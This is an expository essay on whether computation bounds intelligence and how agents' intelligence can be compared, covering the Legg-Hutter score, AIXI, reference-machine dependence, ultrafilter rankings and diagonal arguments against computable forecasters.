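# Whether computational limits bound intelligence, and how relative intelligence can be measured

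## The questions and the terms they use

People, animals, companies and computer programs all take in information about their surroundings and act on it, some much more effectively than others. Three questions about such systems recur in psychology, computer science and control theory. Does computation limit how intelligent a system can become? Can an observer compare the intelligence of any two systems, and on what kind of scale? Must a system that simulates others be more capable than they are in order to control them?

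Psychologists were the first to try to measure intelligence. Alfred Binet's 1905 test set children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child with others of the same age. Such a test ranks people against each other, but it can't be used to rank a fly or a chess program. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a definition that covers all of these, based on what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence have in common. It defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", regardless of what goes on inside the agent. The Legg-Hutter score is the mathematical version of this definition, and there are competing measures.

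The three questions depend on one another. Anyone who claims that intelligence has a ceiling assumes that there can be more or less of it. *Realist and pluralist* views of intelligence disagree about that assumption, and *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) argues that if different forms of intelligence cannot be compared, the idea of an optimal one loses its foundation. That is a little too strong, because each form could still have its own optimum even if there were no single best overall. If nobody can rank the best sprinter against the best swimmer, each may still be unsurpassed in their own event, and a limit on sprinting speed is still a limit. The question about simulators also requires a comparison, since "more capable than the agents it simulates" means nothing without a way to tell which of two agents is more capable.

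### Agents and environments

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has seen so far to what it does next. The environment responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards. A reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter chose rewards for the same reason that animal researchers use food. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat in words, but can feed it when it does the right thing.

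Their own illustration is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the apparatus that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the policy "always guess one" earns 50 cents a round on average, against about 33 cents for guessing at random. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%. The fixed policy then earns an average of 18 cents a round, while a player who keeps count and switches to guessing two soon averages 81 cents. But with fair coins, the player who keeps count does slightly worse than the fixed policy, because an early run of luck will sometimes look like a bias. Neither policy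 is better in both environments, so a judge has to decide how much each environment counts before calling one player more intelligent.

The judge also has to decide how long to watch. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while a second spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by about 936 to 900 after 1,000.

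### Programs and complexity

A computer program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically, and it can always be written as a string of bits. A universal computer can run any program written for any other computer, given an interpreter, which is a program that translates the other machine's instructions. An ordinary laptop is universal except that its memory is limited.

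Something is computable if some program works it out and always finishes, however long that takes. The best move in any chess position is computable because a program could in principle search every line of play to the end, though no existing machine could complete that search from the opening. A computable environment can still be unpredictable. A program only has to be able to work out the probability of each response, which it can do for the two coins even though it cannot predict a toss.

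The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols,

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ and $U$ is the reference machine, the universal computer on which one counts program lengths. Take a string of a million sevens. A program that amounts to "print 7 a million times" produces it, and even with some overhead that is a few hundred bits. Then take a million digits from rolls of a ten-sided die. Spelling them out takes about 3.3 bits per digit, or 3.3 million bits in all, and there is almost certainly no way to do much better. The reason is a matter of counting: short programs are far scarcer than long strings. Fewer than one string in a hundred million of this length has a program that saves even 30 bits.

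The first million digits of pi look as patternless as the die rolls, yet a short program prints them. No program can work out $K$ for every string. A search may find a shorter program and so lower the estimate of $K$, but in general nobody can rule out a still shorter one.

The choice of reference machine affects an object's complexity, but only by a limited amount. If a second universal machine replaces the first, every old program can still run with an interpreter for the first machine placed in front of it. Complexity therefore rises by at most the length of that interpreter, which is the same for every object. A few thousand extra bits are negligible for a string that needs 3.3 million, but they can change which of two short strings counts as simpler.

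### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. When its final report came out in 1940, its 19 members still disagreed, mostly about what "measure" meant. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded by defining measurement as the assignment of numerals by rule. He wrote that there are several kinds of rule, which can be told apart by what changes one can make to all the numbers without making the scale invalid.

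An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. Mineralogists, for example, rank hardness from 1, the softest, to 10, but they could renumber the minerals 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 without losing any information. If intelligence has only an ordinal scale, one agent can be smarter than another, but the question of how much smarter has no meaning.

Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences in degrees represent equal differences in temperature. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. If intelligence were measured on an interval scale, a person could say that Ann is smarter than Bob by as much as Bob is smarter than Carl, but not that Ann is twice as smart as Bob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* illustrates the reason with temperature: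 an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, they are at about 333 and 303, and only this ratio, about 1.1, describes the objects. The kelvin scale is a ratio scale, as are scales of length and duration. To claim that one agent is twice as smart as another, a person would need a ratio scale for intelligence, with a zero that means no intelligence at all.

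Stevens thought that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales", and that they don't need to define zero. Modern IQ scores fit this description. Testers fit them to a bell curve centred on 100, so a score gives a person's position in a population, and 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as 70. The term "human level" has a similar weakness. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) show in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that whether a machine reaches it depends on which problems are in the test and which people took it, often whoever was easy to recruit. They would keep the human reference but define it better. They note that physical scales also began from convenient reference points; the metre was once defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator.

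It may not be possible to rank AI models in a single order. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) says that a leaderboard shows which model is better but not by how much, and one model may beat another on some tasks and lose to it on others. A single ranking requires that every pair be comparable and that the comparisons be transitive, so if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. If some pairs can't be compared, as with the sprinter and the swimmer, the result is only a partial order. At the other extreme, *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) claims that its test measures ability on a full ratio scale, in bits from zero upwards.

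Statisticians have long disagreed about Stevens's scale types. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use the types to design statistical software ignore both the old criticisms and decades of work on data analysis. Their complaint is about which calculations a researcher may run. Using the types to work out which statements about intelligence would stay true if the numbering changed is more modest.

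### Three claims about the limit

Arguments about whether intelligence has a limit often conflate three claims: that intelligence has a maximum, that the maximum is near the human level, and that greater intelligence always brings greater power over the world. These claims require different evidence and different scales of measurement.

Intelligence has a maximum if some possible agent is at least as intelligent as every other. This depends only on how agents rank, so a score that never exceeds 1 does not establish it. For example, replacing each score $x$ on a scale from 0 to infinity with $x/(1+x)$ puts every score below 1, turning 1, 9 and 99 into 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The ranking is unchanged, so if no agent ranked highest before, none does afterwards.

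"Near the human level" describes a distance, so it needs at least an interval scale. The online post *why do people think humans are stupid* argues that the median human is probably closer to the best possible agent with limited resources than to a honeybee, because the human brain seems able to learn anything and people can get round their small working memory with pen and paper. One reply argues that present-day humans may be about as stupid as a species can be and still build a civilisation, since slightly duller ancestors went millions of years without building one. It compares humans to the first gliding dinosaurs, which were poor fliers. Neither side explains how to measure the distances, and without such a measure the honeybee comparison has no definite truth value.

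Limits on brains are a separate matter. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes physical limits that come from neurons and the noisy chemical signals between them. An agent made of something else would have different limits.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat the Legg-Hutter score as having a theoretical maximum, but think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if large groups of machines are counted. They also deny that such intelligence would be all-powerful, because experiments on living things can go only as fast as the biology allows, moving matter takes time and energy, and every measurement has finite precision. But they add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is out of reach.

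Power here means the ability to change one's surroundings. An essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) distinguishes power from capability, and on that basis rejects the idea that superintelligent machines would make human labour superfluous. Greater intelligence does not always bring greater power. Even the most intelligent player cannot beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. In a game described by Legg and Hutter, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" at each. "Yes" earns the note, so by the thirteenth round any sensible player says "Yes", but the stranger has planned from the start to shoot anyone who says it in that round. A player who had not spotted the pattern might say "No" and live, although the sensible player made the better choice on the evidence. These cases are exceptions, and intelligence may still bring power most of the time.

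### Simulating, predicting, imitating and controlling

The question about simulators depends on four verbs that have similar meanings in everyday speech. Simulating a system means running it step by step, at any speed. Predicting it means stating what it will do before it does it. Imitating it means producing behaviour that a given judge cannot distinguish from the original's. Controlling it means keeping chosen features of its behaviour or its effects within chosen limits.

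A computer that takes two days to calculate tomorrow's weather is simulating the weather but not predicting it, because the result comes too late. A fisherman can use a tide table to predict the tides without simulating them. An actor may imitate a surgeon well enough to convince a cinema audience but not another surgeon, so the definition of imitation mentions a judge.

In control engineering, a controller regulates a machine or process called the plant. Legg and Hutter point out that these are the agent and the environment under other names. So when one agent tries to control another, the second is part of the first one's environment. How much the controller has to know about its environment depends on which features it must keep within limits. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at 20 degrees without any model of the people who open the windows.

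## Formal definitions of intelligence, their maximum and their rankings

The coin player who keeps count and the one who always guesses one head each do better in a different environment, so ranking them takes a decision about how much each environment matters. Legg and Hutter make that decision once, for all cases. Their score covers every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight:

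$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth.

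There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence should be preferred. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns is right more often and so receives more reward.

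A complex environment can be easy. For example, an intricate world might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing would be a perfect strategy. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to an agent's theories about its environment, not to its strategies for earning reward.

The resulting ranking is mostly as expected. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher than both Deep Blue and an agent that acts at random. But this learner does badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down in the next round earns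 16 times the reward for resting in that round. The learner mostly rests, while an agent that looks two rounds ahead climbs. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for input from human senses, so some learning algorithms might do better than humans across all environments.

### A toy case with three environments

Suppose that only three environments exist, and that in each one an agent presses one of two buttons, up or down, every round. The reward available is 1/2 in round 1, 1/4 in round 2, 1/8 in round 3 and so on, so an agent's total reward cannot exceed 1. The first environment gives the reward whichever button the agent presses. The second gives it only for pressing up. The third, adapted from an example of Legg and Hutter's, gives it only for pressing a different button from the round before, so it gives nothing in round 1. An agent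 called Steady always presses up, and an agent called Switcher alternates, starting with up.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Steady's reward | Switcher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for any button | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pays for up | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Pays for a change of button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.75** | **about 0.73** |

Steady wins narrowly, but a cleverer agent beats both. It presses up in round 1, keeps pressing up if that earns a reward, and alternates if it doesn't. Only the environment that rewards changes gives no reward in round 1, so the agent then knows whether it is in that environment. It earns every available reward in each environment and scores 0.8125, the highest score possible.

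### The ceiling and the agent that reaches it

The full score also has an upper limit. Legg and Hutter measure program length on a machine where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. If a fair coin toss decides each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The tosses can complete at most one program, so these chances add up to at most 1. The weights therefore also add up to at most 1. Since no environment gives a total reward above 1, no agent can score more than 1.

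Scores can have an upper bound that no agent reaches. For example, if a player who stops in round $n$ of a game receives a reward of $1 - 1/n$, the reward never exceeds 1, but there is no best strategy, because stopping one round later always gives a larger reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, exclude such cases by assuming that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and by discounting later rewards so that the distant future counts for almost nothing. Under these assumptions, some agent achieves the highest possible score.

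That agent is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg derived the score from it. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far. It weights each one by its simplicity and by how probable that environment made the experience, works out the expected reward of every plan, and takes the first action of the best plan. The best agent in the toy case reasons the same way. After a reward in round 1, two environments remain possible, one that rewards pressing any button and one that rewards pressing up. Their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, and pressing up is the best choice in both.

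AIXI has the highest weighted total reward of any agent that starts without knowing which environment it is in, but it does not get the highest reward in every environment. For example, one environment might give the full reward to any agent whose first action is "up" and nothing to the rest, while another does the same for "down". AIXI must miss the reward in at least one of them. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations, but Leike and Hutter prove that programs can come as close to its score as one likes. For instance, a program could store AIXI's first thousand actions in a table and act arbitrarily after that, when little reward remains.

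### The choice of reference machine

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, and so do the scores. Suppose that on another machine the program for "pays for up" takes 3 bits and the program for "pays for a change of button" takes 2. Steady's score then falls to 0.625 and Switcher's is about 0.71, which reverses their order.

The length of an interpreter hardly affects the complexity of a long string, but it can greatly affect an environment's weight, because each bit added to or removed from the environment's shortest program halves or doubles that weight. A 1,000-bit interpreter can change the weight by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$, and the environments with the shortest programs have the largest weights.

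Leike and Hutter show that the choice of reference machine can make an agent look stupid. They construct an environment where rewards depend only on the agent's first action. If it is the action AIXI would take, the environment gives no reward from then on. After any other first action, it gives the maximum reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The argument depends only on AIXI's first action, so it works against any agent whose first action is fixed.

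To give a computable policy a high score, one can rig the machine to put almost all the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once it deviates. The remaining small share, $\varepsilon$, goes to the normal mixture of environments, so an agent that deviates can expect a reward of less than $\varepsilon$. As long as following the policy has a higher expected reward than that, even the best agent on this machine follows it. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, any computable policy, including one that does nothing, comes as close as one likes to the top score on its own machine.

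If the agent has a fixed lifespan, a machine can give every policy the same score. Leike and Hutter start each program with a string of bits that tells the machine which of the agent's actions to reverse. All such strings are equally likely, so both possible actions at each step lead to the same expected reward.

These machines are clearly contrived, but ruling them out requires a test of naturalness. Leike and Hutter, who agree that their own machines are unnatural, report that nobody has found a satisfactory one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight the machines by how easily they simulate one another. He imagined jumping at random from one universal machine to another, with short interpreters making a jump more likely, and looked for the long-run share of time spent on each machine, but no stable set of shares exists.

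A simpler test would accept only machines that have a short interpreter for some standard machine. But somebody would have to choose the standard machine, and some rigged machines would still pass. If an expected reward above 0.001 is enough to keep an agent from deviating from the policy, the rigged machine can run ordinary programs with about ten extra bits. An interpreter for the rigged machine on the standard one has to include a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing.

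Symmetric machines remove a bias that comes from choosing whether a positive number from the environment means a reward or a cost. This choice is arbitrary, as Alexander and Pedersen (2024) explain in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*. A machine is symmetric if every environment is exactly as complex as its counterpart with all rewards and punishments exchanged. Samuel Alexander and Hutter proved that on such a machine, an agent that mistakes rewards for punishments gets the negative of the original agent's score. An agent that ignores rewards gets 0. This gives the scale a meaningful zero, which Stevens's ratio scales require. Requiring symmetry does not single out one machine, because a mechanical procedure can turn any universal machine into a symmetric one.

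A Legg-Hutter score is meaningful only relative to a specified reference machine, and which agent scores highest depends on that machine. The theorems do not establish how much the rankings would differ between two ordinary programming languages.

### How much simple environments count

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, also objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore perform badly in nearly all environments and still rank high.

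Any single complex environment counts for almost nothing, since a weight of $2^{-101}$ is less than $10^{-30}$. The combined weight of complex environments is harder to judge, because the number of environments at each length can grow almost as fast as their individual weights shrink, so the total falls slowly, at a rate that depends on the reference machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated 200,000 valid environments as random programs in BF, a minimal programming language in which each command is a single symbol. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share of the weight fell on programs of 20 or more. Programs of fewer than five symbols made dull environments, while many of those with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to the researchers. The test is far from trivial, but 20 BF symbols amount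 to only about 60 bits, so the experiment doesn't refute Alexander's figure.

One remedy is to select environments by difficulty. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) lists the lack of a real measure of difficulty as a recurring problem in turning the score into a test. Some later tests use Levin complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length.

Another remedy is to restrict the class of environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) allows only games that always end and have bounded scores. This removes many strange environments, including those that punish one wrong move forever. Single-player games give an absolute measure of intelligence, and games for two or more players give a relative one that can rank all the participants. But a game still counts as simple if it has a short description, so the language used to describe games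 has the same influence that the reference machine had before.

### Measures with no top

Bill Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) rates agents by the opponents they can beat instead of by a weighted sum. In each round, the agent tries to guess whether an opposing program will produce a 0 or a 1, and it beats the opponent if from some round onwards it never guesses wrong. Hibbard groups opponents by how much computing time they need for each move, using a list of increasing time limits. An agent's level is the highest limit on the list up to which it beats every opponent.

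A program that repeats 0, 1, 0, 1 is at the bottom of this hierarchy. Programs that simulate the agent and then play the opposite of its guess are much higher. The agent can never beat such an opponent, but the opponent needs somewhat more time than the agent does, so it counts against the agent only at levels that allow that much time. For every level, some agent can reach it. Given enough time, an agent can run all the opponents that the level allows, discard those that don't fit the moves so far, and assume that the first one left is its opponent.

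Hibbard's list therefore has no highest level. But a program that takes longer than every limit on the list eventually allows can beat every opponent at every level, and the list cannot rank two programs that both do this.

Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, ranks agents that know facts instead of collecting rewards. His scale uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers to positions in a sequence that may continue after infinitely many steps. A computable ordinal is one that a program can describe. An agent can recognise some descriptions as describing computable ordinals, and its level is the smallest ordinal at least as large as all the ordinals they describe. There is no largest computable ordinal, so the scale has no top.

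Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures results. One ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

Suppose a woman wants to put ten numbered cards in order. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements is in order, so sorting the cards takes about 21.8 bits of optimisation. If she stops at an arrangement among the best eighth, she has achieved 3 bits. Sorting a full pack of 52 cards takes about 226 bits, and the number grows without limit as cards are added.

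But a patient child can sort a pack of cards, so 226 bits need not indicate much intelligence. Yudkowsky addresses this by taking into account the resources the agent used. The number of bits also depends on how one counts outcomes. If the woman also wants every card face up, and one counts face up and face down as different outcomes, the same sorted pack scores another 52 bits. Picking an arrangement at random achieves about 1.4 bits on average, so zero bits doesn't correspond to chance performance.

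Hibbard's and Yudkowsky's scales have no top because they let the task grow, with slower opponents or longer packs of cards. This is different from merely lacking a largest number, which rescaling could hide. For any one pack, optimisation power has a maximum. The Legg-Hutter score is also limited, because Legg and Hutter fix the environments and their weights in advance, which limits the total reward. Whether intelligence is unbounded therefore depends partly on the measure. It also depends on which agents count as possible. If only programs count, the Legg-Hutter score generally has a ceiling but no best agent, because a longer table of AIXI's actions can always come closer to AIXI's score.

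### Letting environments vote

All these measures depend on a choice of weights, opponents or outcomes. Leike and Hutter prove that one way of avoiding this choice ranks no agent above any other. Under this approach, one agent is more intelligent than another only if it gets at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one. But whenever two agents would get different rewards in some environment, there is a computable environment that leads them to the point where their actions differ, then gives one the maximum reward and the other none. Another environment does the reverse.

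Alexander proposes to settle such disagreements by an election. The agents are the candidates and the environments are the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more in it, or for a tie. To keep the mathematics simple, he considers only agents and environments that never act at random. What remains is to decide which sets of environments are large enough to win, and he wants the winning sets to obey four rules:

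- The empty set does not win.
- Adding supporters to a winning set leaves it winning.
- For any set of environments, either that set wins or the set of all the others does.
- If two sets win, so does their overlap.

A collection of winning sets that obeys all four is an ultrafilter.

The rule about overlaps keeps the ranking transitive. Suppose Ann beats Bob in every environment in one winning set, and Bob beats Carl in every environment in another. Ann is certain to beat Carl only in the environments that belong to both sets, so that overlap must also be a winning set. Simple majorities break this rule. With three environments, the first and second form a majority, and so do the second and third, but the second alone does not. Majority voting can therefore rank Ann above Bob, Bob above Carl, and Carl above Ann.

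If there are finitely many voters, the only ultrafilters are dictatorships, in which a set wins exactly when it contains one particular voter. In the toy case, one of the three environments would decide everything. Alexander shows that this would be a bad measure of intelligence because, for any agent and any single environment, another agent earns the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything that happens.

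With infinitely many voters, there are also ultrafilters without a dictator, called free ultrafilters. The economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann worked out their connection with voting in 1972. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give a concrete example of one.

Using a free ultrafilter to compare agents creates the opposite of the problem Alexander sees in the Legg-Hutter score. If each environment votes once, no finite set of environments can win an election under this method. Only finitely many environments have a complexity of 100 bits or less, so an agent could fail in all of them without losing any election as a result.

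The size of the difference in reward doesn't count either. An agent gets one vote from an environment whether it earns 10,000 more than its rival there or 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 changes nothing important about it. The result is an ordinal scale that covers every pair of agents.

### What follows from the votes

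Alexander uses such an impractical method because it lets him prove general facts about the rankings, which he calls structural properties. One concerns a two-member team that acts as its first member if the first observation is an even number, and as its second member if it is odd. If each member of one such team is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another, the first team is more intelligent.

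That may sound obvious, but it fails for average rewards. Suppose that half of the environments are even and half are odd:

| Agent | Even environments | Odd environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Bob | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Carl | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dora | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Ann and Bob have much better averages than Carl and Dora. But if Ann and Carl handle the even environments for their teams, and Bob and Dora the odd ones, Ann and Bob's team earns 0.4 everywhere, while Carl and Dora's earns 0.5. Under an ultrafilter, either the even environments or the odd ones are a winning set. If the even ones are, only the agents who handle them matter, so Ann can rank above Carl only by beating him there, which also puts her team above his. Alexander leaves open whether the Legg-Hutter score also guarantees that a team ranks higher when its members do.

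The proof also exposes a weakness: under an ultrafilter, a team of this kind always ties with one of its members. A translator who knows only French and a translator who knows only Japanese could form a team that handles both languages, but the team would rank no higher than the higher-ranked translator. Alexander acknowledges that real intelligence is less monolithic than his comparators make it.

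He also considers quitters, agents that stop playing once their total reward reaches a certain level. Assume that agents get no reward after quitting and that no single reward exceeds 1. Suppose Ann is more intelligent than Bob, and Bob would rank just as high if he quit on reaching a total of 10. Then Ann can quit on reaching 11 and still rank above him, because Bob collects less than 11 in almost every environment, in the ultrafilter's sense of "almost every". If rewards are never negative, quitting can't make an agent more intelligent. If rewards can be negative, an agent that quits early may avoid later losses, and whether quitting is smarter depends on how much risk one is willing to accept.

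All of this holds for every ultrafilter, but different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, as different reference machines can. Alexander considers this an advantage, because different electorates may represent different kinds of intelligence. But since nobody can specify a free ultrafilter, nobody can work out which agent wins a closely divided election. The method gives a definite answer only when all but finitely many environments agree, or when a theorem like the one about teams applies.

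Alexander and Pedersen have also used ultrafilters to repair a defect in the Legg-Hutter score. In their Garden of Eden environment, an agent's total reward is 1 if it never takes a forbidden action and 0 if it ever does. One agent takes the forbidden action with a probability of 0.0001% in each round, and another does so with a probability of 99.999%. After 1,000 rounds, the first agent still has a 99.9% chance of never having taken the action, while the second has practically none. But over infinitely many rounds both are certain to take it, so both have an expected total reward of 0. With a carefully chosen reference machine, their Legg-Hutter scores depend only on this environment, so the two agents tie.

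One way to break the tie is to calculate both agents' scores after each round and treat each round's comparison as a vote on which agent ranks higher. The resulting scores are hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive fraction). Both agents' scores are infinitesimal, but the cautious agent's is larger. Alexander and Pedersen suspect that similar ties also occur on more familiar machines, but they could not show one because the infinite sum is too hard to work with.

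### An impossibility theorem

Ultrafilter comparators have strange properties, but other methods of comparing agents have limits too. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no method, whether it uses numerical scores or elections, can have both of two seemingly reasonable features.

Some researchers let the environment send the first signal, and others let the agent act first. Legg and Hutter let the environment start, and say that this is not a serious restriction. To use an agent that expects a signal first in a setting where the agent must act first, researchers can give it a fake first signal with a blank observation and a reward of 0. It seems reasonable to require that this conversion preserve the ranking of agents.

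A sabotaged copy of an intelligent agent behaves exactly like the original if the first signal is blank. After any other first signal, it treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards, so it uses all its intelligence to perform badly. It also seems reasonable to require that at least one agent rank above its sabotaged copy.

The two requirements contradict each other. After conversion, every agent receives the blank signal first, so the copy never behaves differently from the original. The converted agents are identical, so neither can rank above the other. If the conversion preserves rankings, the original and its copy must also have ranked equally before it.

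The proof is valid but shows less than the name "impossibility theorem" suggests. The conversion discards everything an agent would do after a first signal that isn't blank, so it is unsurprising that a ranking based on the whole agent can change. Someone who compares agents under a single convention can reject the first requirement and keep the second. Rankings are therefore specific to a formal setting, and a laboratory that converts agents from another setting may find that a new model no longer ranks above the old one.

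A later version of the paper drops this theorem and examines how much it matters whether agents and environments can act at random. Each can be random or deterministic, which gives four settings. Alexander and Pedersen look for translations between settings that preserve which of two agents earns more, and find that no two of the four can each be translated into the other if rewards are whole numbers. An agent that mixes two strategies at random can have any of infinitely many expected rewards between theirs, but only finitely many whole numbers lie between any two. Whether the result also holds for fractional rewards is an open question.

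## What no computable agent can do

In Bill Hibbard's hierarchy, an agent can never beat an opponent that simulates it and plays the opposite of its guess. The same strategy defeats every computable forecaster and takes three lines of code. Let `forecast` be any program that reads the bits so far and always outputs 0 or 1 as its guess for the next one.

```
seen = ""
while True:
    seen = seen + opposite(forecast(seen))
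```

The program runs the forecaster, writes down the opposite of its guess, and repeats this forever. Suppose the forecaster guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. It starts by guessing 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the third bit is 1. The sequence keeps alternating, which makes it easy to predict, but this forecaster is wrong every time. A better forecaster would detect the alternation, but the program would then write a different sequence. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of bits. Cantor went down the diagonal of the list, reversing the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second and so on, to produce a sequence that differs from every one on the list.

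Legg shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program can also defeat a forecaster that guesses at random. The program estimates how likely the forecaster is to guess 0 or 1 next and outputs the less likely bit, so the forecaster does no better than a coin toss.

### The halting problem

The argument only works if `forecast` always returns an answer. If it got stuck on some input, the three-line program would get stuck too. No general test can rule this out in advance, because Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

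The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "it finishes" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Many programs are easy to check, and anyone can confirm that a program finishes by running it until it does, but no method can also recognise every program that runs forever.

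### How complex a good forecaster must be

Legg counts a sequence as learned if the forecaster makes only finitely many mistakes on it, however long that takes. By this standard, very simple forecasters can learn some very complex sequences. A forecaster that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if it begins with a million random bits. Learning every sequence up to a given complexity is much harder.

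Legg proves that for every number $n$, some forecaster learns all the sequences that programs of up to $n$ bits can generate. It runs all those programs side by side and predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the bits so far. Some of the programs will stall, and because of the halting problem the forecaster has no general way to tell which ones. Legg therefore gives it the number of programs that go on producing output forever. Once that many programs have produced enough bits, the forecaster stops waiting for the rest. For $n = 1{,}000$, this number takes up about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the forecaster's code is the same for every $n$. But no general method can find the number, so the proof shows that the forecaster exists without giving a way to build it.

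A much shorter forecaster could not do the same job. If the forecaster were only 500 bits long, the three-line program would use it to generate a sequence that it always gets wrong. That sequence would have a complexity of 500 bits plus a small constant for the extra lines, which is well under 1,000, so the forecaster would fail on a sequence it was supposed to learn. To learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, a forecaster must have a complexity of about $n$.

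It also follows that no computable forecaster is the best. For each one, there is a sequence it never learns to predict. An improved version can predict that sequence for as long as the data match it, and switch to the original forecaster at the first mismatch. It learns this sequence as well as everything the original could learn, because every other sequence differs from this one at some point. The improved version is only a few lines longer, but there is still a sequence that it can't learn, although no one sequence defeats every computable forecaster. Legg extends his results to agents that collect rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

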